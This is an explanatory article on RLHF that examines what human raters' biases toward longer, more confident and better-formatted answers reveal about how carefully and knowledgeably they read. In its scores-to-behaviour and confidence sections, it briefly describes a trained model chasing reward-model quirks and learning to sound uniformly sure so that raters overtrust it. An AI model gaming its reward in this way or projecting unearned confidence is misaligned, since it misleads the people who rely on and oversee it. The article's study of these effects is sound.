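# What Length, Confidence and Formatting Biases Reveal About Human Raters

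## How human comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, train a second network to predict them, and then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from that network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people can often compare two answers when they would struggle to write an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct version to imitate. Developers can now use automatic checks for mathematics and code, but human comparisons still matter where no such check exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story.

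People tend to pick answers that are longer, more assertive, more neatly formatted and more agreeable, and quality only partly explains this preference. For a developer, these known biases are a flaw in the data, but they are also evidence of how closely the raters read, what they knew, how much time they had and what they believed. How much can we learn about raters from their biases, and does a language model that gets higher scores by exploiting a bias also learn something about them?

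### One pair and the people who judge it

Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked whether the system knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 replied that the president was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and added that political positions can change and recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. A rater here is anyone who compares or scores model answers, whether a paid contractor, a crowdworker who takes small jobs online, or a chatbot user who votes. The two answers and the record of the choice make up a preference pair.

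GPT-4's answer may have won because it was correct, since Zuma had left office in 2018, but it was also longer (33 words against two), written in full sentences and included courteous advice. A rater who knew the answer, one who looked it up and one who simply liked the fuller reply would all have made the same choice, and the reward model receives only that choice, without the reason for it.

The people who make these choices differ a great deal from project to project. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and selected them partly for agreement with the researchers' own rankings. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning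 from Human Feedback*, 2022) recruited mainly on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They judged workers by how well they wrote and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. At one point, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues built at NVIDIA, drew on more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. They needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software experience to judge code. Three to five people judged each pair independently and justified their choice in a sentence or two.

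Raters often disagree. The raters whose choices trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time.

Some raters are LLM judges, which are language models used in place of human raters. *TaP* (2025) describes a test in which people and language models did the same task of choosing answer A, answer B or a tie. Agreement was nearly 80% among the people and over 90% among the models. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because judges with the same bias also agree. Human ratings can also draw on a language model's judgement. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), human raters could ask a leading language model whether an answer was correct, so a bias in data collected this way may come partly from the model. Wang and colleagues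 allowed raters to search the web but banned language models.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is a network that takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. Developers often build it from a language model by swapping the final layer, which predicts the next word, for one that outputs one value. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

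P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Suppose GPT-4's answer about South Africa scores 1.5 and Flan-T5-XXL's scores 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and 1/(1 + e^(−1.1)) is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that three raters in four will choose GPT-4's answer. Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 2.2 predicts nine in ten. Adding 10 points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

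Training adjusts the network to minimize a loss, which for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If GPT-4's answer scores 1.1 higher than the other, the loss is 0.29 when the rater picked GPT-4's answer and 1.39 when the rater picked the other one. The unexpected choice also changes the scores more, because the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice. That magnitude is 0.25 for the expected choice and 0.75 for the unexpected one. If raters prefer GPT-4's answer three to one, three gradients of 0.25 cancel one of 0.75, and the difference settles at 1.1.

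Real datasets rarely contain enough judgements of one pair for that, so the network has to generalise from features that many pairs share. Liu and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of features, such as a set number of points for a correct answer and another for every extra hundred words. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the chosen and rejected answers. Any feature that helps predict the choice can get weight. Reward models can predict choices very well. When Bai and colleagues trained one on comparisons of helpfulness alone, its scores closely matched how often people actually chose each answer.

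### Why a habit looks like a reason

A reward model can predict raters' choices well without capturing the reasons for them. Suppose two groups of raters see the same hundred pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer. Raters in one group check every fact and pick the correct answer, which is the longer one in 75 of the pairs. Raters in the other group check nothing and pick the longer answer three times in four out of habit. If the reward model has no way to detect correctness, it learns from either group to score the longer answer 1.1 points higher.

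Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real frequencies of choice. They start from the choices and do not assume that raters have hidden scores in their heads. The calculation uses only the frequencies, regardless of how they came about. The ideal fit reproduces them exactly if any set of scores can. Otherwise, as could happen if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives the nearest approximation.

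Reward models can often detect some features more easily than others, which makes these biases worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of mathematics, where correctness has to be checked step by step, so the reward model relies on how detailed a solution looks. If the better answers across a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the reward model can also learn to reward those features on questions where they are irrelevant.

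Collecting more data does not solve this problem if the new comparisons resemble the old ones. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which an irrelevant feature gains weight: it may predict the winner directly, or it may correlate with real quality and so gain some of quality's predictive power. Both depend on the kind of pairs collected, not on how many there are. The paper studies the effect of adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the irrelevant feature, with the winner chosen by coin flip. These ties reduce the feature's weight, but whoever makes them has to decide beforehand that length, for instance, should not count, and that decision cannot be derived from the raters' original choices.

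Averaging over many raters does not remove errors that the raters share. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) let a rater's preferences depend on a temporary state, such as strain or inattention, and show that the reward model fits the average preference over all the states in the data. Suppose that attentive raters split evenly between a long and a short answer, that strained raters pick the long one 70% of the time, and that half the choices come from strained raters. The long answer is then chosen 60% of the time on average, and the reward model scores it 0.4 points higher no matter how many choices are collected. It is still a hypothesis that working conditions shift preferences in this way; Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose tests for it but report no measurements.

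### From scores to behaviour

Once the reward model is ready, training can continue without the raters. Ouyang and colleagues ran the last stage of InstructGPT's training on about 31,000 customer requests with no human judgements attached. The language model being trained is called the policy because it can be seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, for InstructGPT) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

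Without a brake, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model, and maximise

average score − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference model)

where β sets the price of drifting away. A large β keeps the policy close to its old behaviour, while a small one lets it chase the score. This trade-off has an exact solution, in which an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, fits the policy to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, but it does not escape the problem: it is the method for which Moya and colleagues derived their two routes.

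If the reward model has learned to score longer replies higher, the policy will tend to give a longer reply when someone asks for the name of a president, even when the name alone would do. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits this effect, but it does not separate the part of the score that comes from raters checking the answers from the part that comes from habit.

### Taste, shortcut or obedience

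A cue is a feature of an answer, such as its length, tone or bullet points, that a rater can see without checking the content and may take as a sign of quality. For example, Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that did not work, even though they had told the crowdworkers that lying is not helpful. A rater can see a link at a glance but has to click it to find out whether it works.

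Rater bias is a preference for a cue that remains when answers are equally good, or that the rater would drop after checking. The definition deliberately covers harmless tastes as well as mistakes. A trace is a pattern in choices, reward scores or a trained model's behaviour from which one can infer something about the rater. The preference for dead links is a trace because the people who chose those answers had probably not tried the links. This doesn't show that they were lazy, since Bai and colleagues did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

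Raters' judgments can also reflect the firm that manages them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters managed by Scale AI mostly called one answer plainly "better", while raters from another firm, Translated, more often judged the two answers nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms may train raters to judge more or less boldly. They add that the questions given to Translated's raters, which were in languages other than English, may have been easier, with smaller differences between the answers.

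Some judgements may reflect no preference at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked at 683 cases in PRISM where one rater had scored nearly identical material twice. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these cases. One rater gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Raters may be more consistent when they choose between two answers than when they give scores, as they did here, but these results are a reason not to assume that every recorded judgement expresses a settled view.

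A preference for longer answers could be a matter of taste. Some people want the background along with the fact, and fact-checking both answers wouldn't change that. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, offering them answers written to express different values. They found that preferences varied widely within every country, and these differences were not mistakes.

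The same preference could be a shortcut. A rater who wants the correct and complete answer, but lacks the time or knowledge to identify it, may treat length as a sign of it. The choice then doesn't reliably show what the rater wants, and a proper check would sometimes reverse it.

A rater's choice may also reflect the instructions they were given. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, asked whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. When Ouyang and colleagues collected InstructGPT's training data, they told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness, but they reversed that order for the final evaluations. A rater who chose a more helpful but less truthful answer while labeling the training data may have been following instructions.

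How a developer should handle raters' bias toward long answers depends partly on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide as representatives of the public. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule a preference for length that they do not share. If raters provide evidence about correctness, that preference is an error. If they have the authority to decide for the public, they may be entitled to the long answers they prefer.

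The written guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference tell raters to prefer answers that paragraphs, lists and tables make more readable, and to call an answer "much better" if the difference in readability and formatting is major. A preference for lists in this dataset may therefore come more from the guidelines than from the raters. A preference for sheer length would be much harder to explain that way, because the guidelines say that length should normally not count and that the shorter of two tied answers should win slightly. Yet 31.2% of the written justifications contain words to do with verbosity. That count does not distinguish praise from complaint, and a longer answer can also win legitimately because the guidelines reward completeness.

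## Why raters choose longer answers

Raters tend to choose the longer of two answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier studies that found this across several ways of collecting preferences. The tendency also appears among people who vote while using a chatbot, without following a data firm's grading guidelines.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) ranks language models by the votes of people already using the company's chat application. The application occasionally offered a user two answers to the same message, one from the model the user had been talking to and one from a rival, without naming either model. The user could pick either answer, or call both good or both bad. The left answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) shorter than the right one, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. If it makes no difference which side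 an answer appears on, the remaining 13% were ties, and the longer answer won about 77% of the comparisons that had a winner.

But a gap of 1,500 words is extreme, and the shorter answer in such a pair may have been a refusal or a one-line reply to a request for an essay, so these figures don't measure how much length matters when the content is the same. Most of the messages were everyday conversation, and about 60% of the users voted three times or fewer.

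The tendency to choose longer answers can also be very slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that in the public dataset of choices by Anthropic's crowdworkers, chosen replies were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones. Most pairs were nearly equal in length, so raters had little difference in length to respond to. The dataset also includes pairs compared for harmlessness, where a long reply to a dangerous request may well be the worse one.

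LLM judges also favor longer answers, but studies disagree on whether their bias is stronger than people's. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares models that converse by speech, reports a length bias of 12.9% in people and 17.3% in LLM judges. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with people 419 times, and in 248 of those cases it picked a long answer while they picked a concise one. But in *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) found slightly more length bias in people than in GPT-4 when both compared answers in ten Indian languages.

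### How few comparisons expose a bias

An average difference of three words is small, but even a slight preference can be detected without much data. If raters were indifferent to length, the longer answer would win about half the time, with a standard error of 0.5/√n over n independent comparisons. For 1,600 comparisons, that is 0.5/40, or 1.25 percentage points. A win rate of 52.5% would be two standard errors above 50%, a common threshold for treating a difference as more than luck. In the Bradley–Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a score difference of only 0.1.

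The required number of comparisons is 1/d², where d is the preference's distance from one half. A preference of 51% needs 10,000 comparisons to reach the threshold, while one of 67% needs about 35. A careful researcher would collect more than this minimum, because a true preference of 52.5% would fall short of the threshold about half the time by chance with its minimum of 1,600 comparisons. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,100.

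Anthropic's dataset has 160,800 training pairs, enough for a preference of 50.25% to reach the threshold. A reward model can therefore learn a bias too small for any rater to notice in their own choices. However, the formula assumes the comparisons are independent. When a few people make most of the choices, as happened for a time at Anthropic, their personal habits are counted repeatedly, and the real uncertainty is larger.

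### Adding length to the Bradley–Terry model

Longer answers might win simply because better models write more. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a method called style control for separating the effect of length from that of model quality. LMSYS was the group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models.

The method starts from the Bradley–Terry model but gives a score s to each language model instead of each answer. Without style control, the log-odds that model A beats model B are s(A) − s(B). Style control adds a term for length:

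log-odds(A beats B) = s(A) − s(B) + γz

To calculate z, LMSYS takes the difference between the two answers' lengths and divides it by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS normalises these values so that the effect of length can be compared with that of other features. A logistic regression on all the votes then estimates γ and every model's score together.

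The coefficient γ, which LMSYS estimated at 0.267, is the change in log-odds for one unit of z when the models' scores stay the same. Two equally strong models split the votes evenly when z is zero. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual after normalising, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer wins 56.6% of the time, and one whose answer is two longer wins 63%. When LMSYS added headers, bold text and lists to the regression, the coefficient for length fell only to 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031.

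These corrections can change rankings substantially. When the regression controlled only for length, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 15th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 5th. In Showdown, where Scale AI used a similar regression, controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applied the same idea earlier to an LLM judge. It used a regression to predict which answer the judge would prefer if both were equally long. This adjustment raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. One would expect this if length influenced the judge more than it influenced Chatbot Arena's voters.

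Style control's main weakness is that it holds the model constant but not the quality of each answer. A model may write more on the questions where it has more to say. If voters then choose those longer answers for their content, γ still rises. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps can make an answer both longer and better. It calls for randomised trials.

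Some evidence suggests that raters' preference for longer answers is partly deserved. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two methods that weaken the link between length and reward. Both methods made reward models worse at predicting people's choices overall, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favour the longer answer.

### Reversing which answer is longer

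For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 practising lawyers to judge documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks. For each task, the model was instructed to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. When the lawyers compared two documents, they picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. A rater who always chose the longer document would have scored almost perfectly, so the lawyers were clearly not judging by length alone.

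To find out how much length had mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge some of their pairs again. They kept each excellent document but had the model rewrite the weaker one to roughly reverse the difference in length. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Across 300 comparisons, the excellent documents' share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

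Yang and colleagues then split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q for everything else. They assume that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the effects of all other differences stay the same:

- before the change: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the change: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives about 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. Length is therefore associated with about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is rough because there were only 12 raters, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

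Yang and colleagues warn that this 66% is not necessarily bias. The instructions for excellent work asked for completeness and analytical depth, which take space, so better documents tended to be longer. The longer versions of the weaker documents may also have contained more useful analysis than the originals. In that case, the lawyers had a good reason to change their minds, and the assumption behind the calculation is wrong.

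### Long essays and their marks

Examiners were giving longer answers higher marks long before chatbots. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which most studies found correlations of 0.50 to 0.70 between the length of a written answer and its mark. The paper's first study used 2,389 essays written in English within 30 minutes by secondary-school students in Germany and Switzerland, and marked by trained professional raters. The students' English proficiency and background together explained 38% of the variation in marks, and adding word count raised this to 62%.

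This could mean that the professionals overvalued length, but the measure of proficiency was incomplete. It combined school grades, reading and listening tests, and the students' confidence in their own writing, and included no separate writing test. Word count may therefore partly reflect a real ability to develop an argument in limited time.

For their second study, Fleckenstein and colleagues selected 45 of the essays so that length was unrelated to the professional mark, and asked 84 trainee teachers to mark nine each. Short essays averaged 3.11 on a scale from 0 to 5 and long ones 2.70, the opposite of what we would expect if length itself impressed the trainees. The difference was greatest among the weak essays, where short ones averaged 2.33 and long ones 1.49.

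A bias in the professional marks could explain this reversal. If the professionals gave extra credit for length, a long essay that they marked 3 was worse than a short essay with the same mark, and an unbiased reader would mark it lower. Fleckenstein and colleagues mention this possibility but find it implausible that inexperienced trainees were less biased than trained raters. They suggest instead that many teachers of English as a foreign language see writing mainly as avoiding mistakes, and expect more mistakes in a longer text. The data cannot show which explanation is right, because the professional marks are the only available measure of quality and may themselves be biased toward length.

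### Coverage, effort and counting

A rater may prefer a longer answer because it covers more of the question or because it looks like more work went into it. In Showdown, users favoured answers that took longer to load, even in a regression that controlled for length and formatting, which hints that apparent effort matters. Scale AI suspects that people unconsciously take the wait as a sign of deeper thinking, but adds that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible.

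A rater may also follow a rule of thumb of the kind psychologists studied in persuasion experiments in the 1980s. In one experiment, by Petty and Cacioppo (1984), which *論拠の質と数は区別しよう* summarises in Japanese, participants read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for introducing a graduation exam. When the exam was ten years away, the number of arguments affected their opinions but the quality did not. When it was due the next year, additional strong arguments made the message more persuasive, and additional weak ones made it less so. Participants seem to have relied on the number of arguments when they had little at stake and evaluated the arguments themselves when they had more.

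The counting effect does not always appear. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, another experiment with three or nine arguments, found no significant main effect of the number of arguments. More arguments can also sway people who are paying attention. In Chaiken's (1980) *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, participants who were told they would later discuss a message's topic changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two. Six arguments may give a careful reader more reason to agree, so preferring the longer text doesn't necessarily mean the reader was careless.

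To separate the effect of length from that of content, a study has to vary the number of words and keep the arguments the same. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, gave 120 students an interview with a man who opposed environmental preservation. He always made three arguments, but one version used about twice as many words as the other. People in a pretest rated the long and short arguments as similarly strong. Before the interview, the students had listed what they knew about preservation and what they had done about it. Those who listed the least were more persuaded by the long version, while length made no significant difference to the others.

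Wood and colleagues explain this by a rule people learn from experience. Strong arguments are often long and detailed, so someone who can't judge the content may assume that a long argument is strong. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference between the groups' responses to length was not itself statistically significant. The experiments also measured changes of opinion after a single message, and choosing between two answers may work differently.

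### Where the preference levels off or reverses

In the study of Indian languages by Watts and colleagues, raters' preference for longer answers grew with the difference in length at first but weakened once the gap exceeded 100 words. If raters simply rewarded apparent effort, it should have kept growing. Answers were limited to 300 words, and Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest contained gibberish, because the models were weak in these languages. If so, the raters had read enough to notice, which fits a preference for coverage better than one for effort, since gibberish covers nothing. In Showdown, where the models were newer and most messages were in English, the preference kept growing over much larger gaps.

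By contrast, the lawyers in the original comparisons picked the longer and supposedly better document 64.0% of the time when the length gap was at most 337 words, and 65.7% of the time when it was over 960. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that the size of the gap mattered, although switching which document was longer changed many choices. A rule such as "the longer one is probably better" would produce this result. Coverage could too, if the first few hundred extra words contained most of what the lawyers valued.

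Length can also affect how well people judge an answer. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to assess a language model's answers to reasoning problems, some of which had a wrong conclusion. Participants recognised wrong answers about 54% of the time when the explanation was medium-length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. Raters may have too little to check in a very short explanation and too much to read in a long one. However, the sample was small, and the short, medium and long explanations were for different problems, so some errors may have been easier to spot regardless of length.

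The cases where the preference for length reverses tell us more about raters than the preference itself. Extra weak arguments put off readers who had a stake in the exam, and extra length lowered the scores of weak essays far more than those of good ones. Raters who only counted arguments or rewarded effort would not produce these results. Raters can prefer longer answers without reading them, but they have to read at least part of them to mark down only the poor ones.

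## Why confident wording passes for accuracy

A rater can read an answer closely and still not know whether it is true. A rater checking the claim that a bottle of sloe gin needs half a cup of sugar has to know the recipe or look it up. But the rater can tell how sure the answer sounds just by reading it. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether raters judge an answer's accuracy by how confident it sounds.

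### Hidden instructions to sound sure

Hosking and colleagues had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some requests also told the model to write in one of four ways: with authority, as if it knew the topic very well; with caution and uncertainty; in simple language; or in complex language. The raters never saw these instructions. One group of crowdworkers marked the 1,500 answers for factual mistakes and other errors, a second group rated their overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and how complex they sounded.

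An instruction to sound sure may also change how often a model is wrong. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 of the answers themselves and used their own marks as the standard. These are the shares of answers with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
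| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. They also ranked the three types in reverse order of accuracy, marking the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which had the most. The cautious answers may have been more accurate partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

These percentages are rough because they rest on few wrong answers, about 6 in the cautious group and 14 in the assertive one if the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five kinds of instruction. The researchers also knew what they were testing and could often have guessed the instruction from the tone.

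Crowdworkers found factual errors about equally often in complex and simple answers. Complex language did not hide errors the way confident wording did, so not every sign of expertise impressed them.

The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and median pay was a little over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes on each. In *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training* (2024), Hosking explains that the researchers checked more carefully because they had a stake in the study.

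### Assertiveness and rated quality

Answers that sounded more assertive got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues warn that this doesn't show which causes which. Assertive answers may be better, or people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

The hidden instructions only partly resolve this. Raters scored cautious answers lowest for quality and assertive answers slightly higher than ordinary ones. But the cautious instruction changed more than the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model replied that it didn't know much about that and described how to make regular gin instead, an answer that even an unbiased rater would mark down.

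Factual errors also had little effect on quality ratings. In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues used one group's error marks to predict another group's quality ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted rating most, and a factual error lowered it much less. A reward model trained on such ratings would get only a weak signal about truth, even without the distortion from tone.

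There is some evidence that training passes this preference on to models. Llama 2 13B, whose training included RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

### Confidence as evidence

Human advisers benefit from sounding sure too. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked students to judge two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated chances roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) reports that both advisers were right about the same number of stocks, yet two thirds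 of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Price and Stone attribute this preference to a confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

That assumption is reasonable if people usually sound surer when they are right. Suppose that 70% of answers are right, and that 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound assertive. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim in the light of new evidence, then gives

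P(right | assertive) = (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.56 / 0.68 ≈ 0.82

Of 100 answers, 68 sound assertive and 32 sound hesitant. Of the assertive answers, 56 (82%) are right, compared with 14 (44%) of the hesitant ones. A rater who can't check the answers therefore has good reason to prefer the assertive one.

Now suppose that the model learns to sound equally sure of everything. All 100 answers are assertive and 70 are right, so an assertive answer has a 70% chance of being right, which is the model's overall accuracy. A rater who still relies on the old pattern assumes it has an 82% chance, and so expects about 18 errors in the 100 answers when there are actually 30.

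A more accurate model makes this mistake smaller but doesn't remove it. If 95% of answers are right and the rater keeps the same habit, the rater's trust in an assertive answer rises to 97.4%. The excess trust falls from 12 percentage points to 2.4, but the rater still expects only about half as many errors as there are.

Real models fall somewhere between these two cases. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertive a model's explanations sounded with its internal certainty about whether political statements were true. The two were only weakly related, and the explanations often sounded assertive when internal certainty was low.

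Later work suggests that models still have trouble judging their own reliability. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models overestimated which tasks they could solve, and that newer models were not consistently better at this. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models are more confident in their own answer than in the identical answer from a user, whether or not it is correct. A model that misjudges its own reliability can't consistently hedge in the right places, though neither result is about tone directly.

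### Changing only how sure an answer sounds

The hidden instructions in Hosking and colleagues' experiment changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied tone separately from content by swapping individual words. They had GPT-4V explain moral judgements about scenes with pictures, and planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in many of the explanations. They then made some versions hesitant, using words such as "might" and "perhaps", and others confident, using words such as "definitely" and "obvious". Each of 800 crowdworkers saw one explanation.

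The crowdworkers reported an error in 50.4% of the hesitant explanations, 47.0% of those with the original wording and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the model's judgement and their stated trust in it hardly changed. Confident wording therefore seems to have made people read the explanations less critically without making them trust the model more. Asking raters whether they trust an answer would not reveal this effect.

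But part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. Detection rates for the three kinds of planted error average about 58%, well above all three figures for tone, so the tone figures probably include explanations with no planted error.

Explicit statements of confidence change how much people trust an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the chance that its answer was right. Some explanations began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and people's estimates fell in that order. Longer explanations also raised the estimates, but they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

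Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates tracked the truth better. Participants were right to pay attention to wording when it was informative. They had little else to go on, because the questions were hard and few participants had the expertise to answer them. When they overruled the model on a multiple-choice question, they were right only 33% of the time.

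Experiments from 2026 support this. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedging exactly the turns where the AI was wrong cut people's acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34% without significantly changing their acceptance of correct turns. When the system hedged based on its own uncertainty, only 69% of the hedges fell on errors, and no change in acceptance was statistically significant. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people were more confident in their own decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

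People still respond to expressed certainty, but it is less clear how much the newest models' wording produces this effect. Steyvers and colleagues used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all now old, as is GPT-4V. Park and colleagues also looked at explanations from newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across the six models they examined, words of certainty appeared in roughly 35–50% of explanations and hedges in 24–48%. The models did not always sound certain, although some of the prompts asked them to state how certain they were.

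### The price of checking

A rater who has looked up a fact doesn't need to rely on tone to judge whether a claim is right. If tone still affects the judgement, the rater probably didn't settle the matter by checking, because checking would have taken more time or knowledge than the rater had or was willing to use.

In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), participants guessed people's weights from photographs with the help of a fictional adviser who stated either high or low confidence. Accurate guesses earned lottery tickets, up to two per photograph. Some participants could give up one ticket to find out how accurate the adviser's next estimate was. They did this an average of 1.58 times in five rounds when the adviser sounded unsure, but 0.63 times when the adviser sounded confident.

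Confident advisers were about twice as persuasive as unsure ones among participants who never paid to check, but confidence made no difference among those who paid at least once. This fits the idea that tone matters when people don't check, but participants chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The Bayesian example shows why a confident tone discourages checking. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of finding an error, multiplied by the value of finding it, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose a check takes two minutes and the rater would give eight minutes to catch an error. At the true error rate of 30%, a check is worth 2.4 minutes, so the rater should do it. But a rater who thinks the answer is 82% likely to be correct sees only an 18% chance of error, values the check at 1.4 minutes and skips the one step that could have corrected the mistaken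 trust.

Hosking and colleagues' results partly support this account. Assertiveness had no significant effect on whether crowdworkers noticed irrelevant material, bad formatting or self-contradiction, which they could find without looking anything up. It did affect whether they noticed factual errors and misstatements of the source text, which take more work to find.

The difficulty of checking doesn't explain so well why crowdworkers missed repetition, which anyone who reads the whole answer can notice. The researchers found it in 10.5% of assertive answers and the crowdworkers in only 1.2%. Crowdworkers also marked answers as less factual when they belonged to a different request, even though they were told to ignore the request when judging facts. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression early and let it influence their other judgements. If an assertive tone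 improves that impression, it can hide errors that are easy to spot as well as ones that are hard to spot.

Even where the effort of checking explains the bias, raters may have been either unable or unwilling to make that effort. Steyvers and colleagues told participants who judged short answers not to look them up, while Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were allowed to search but had little time.

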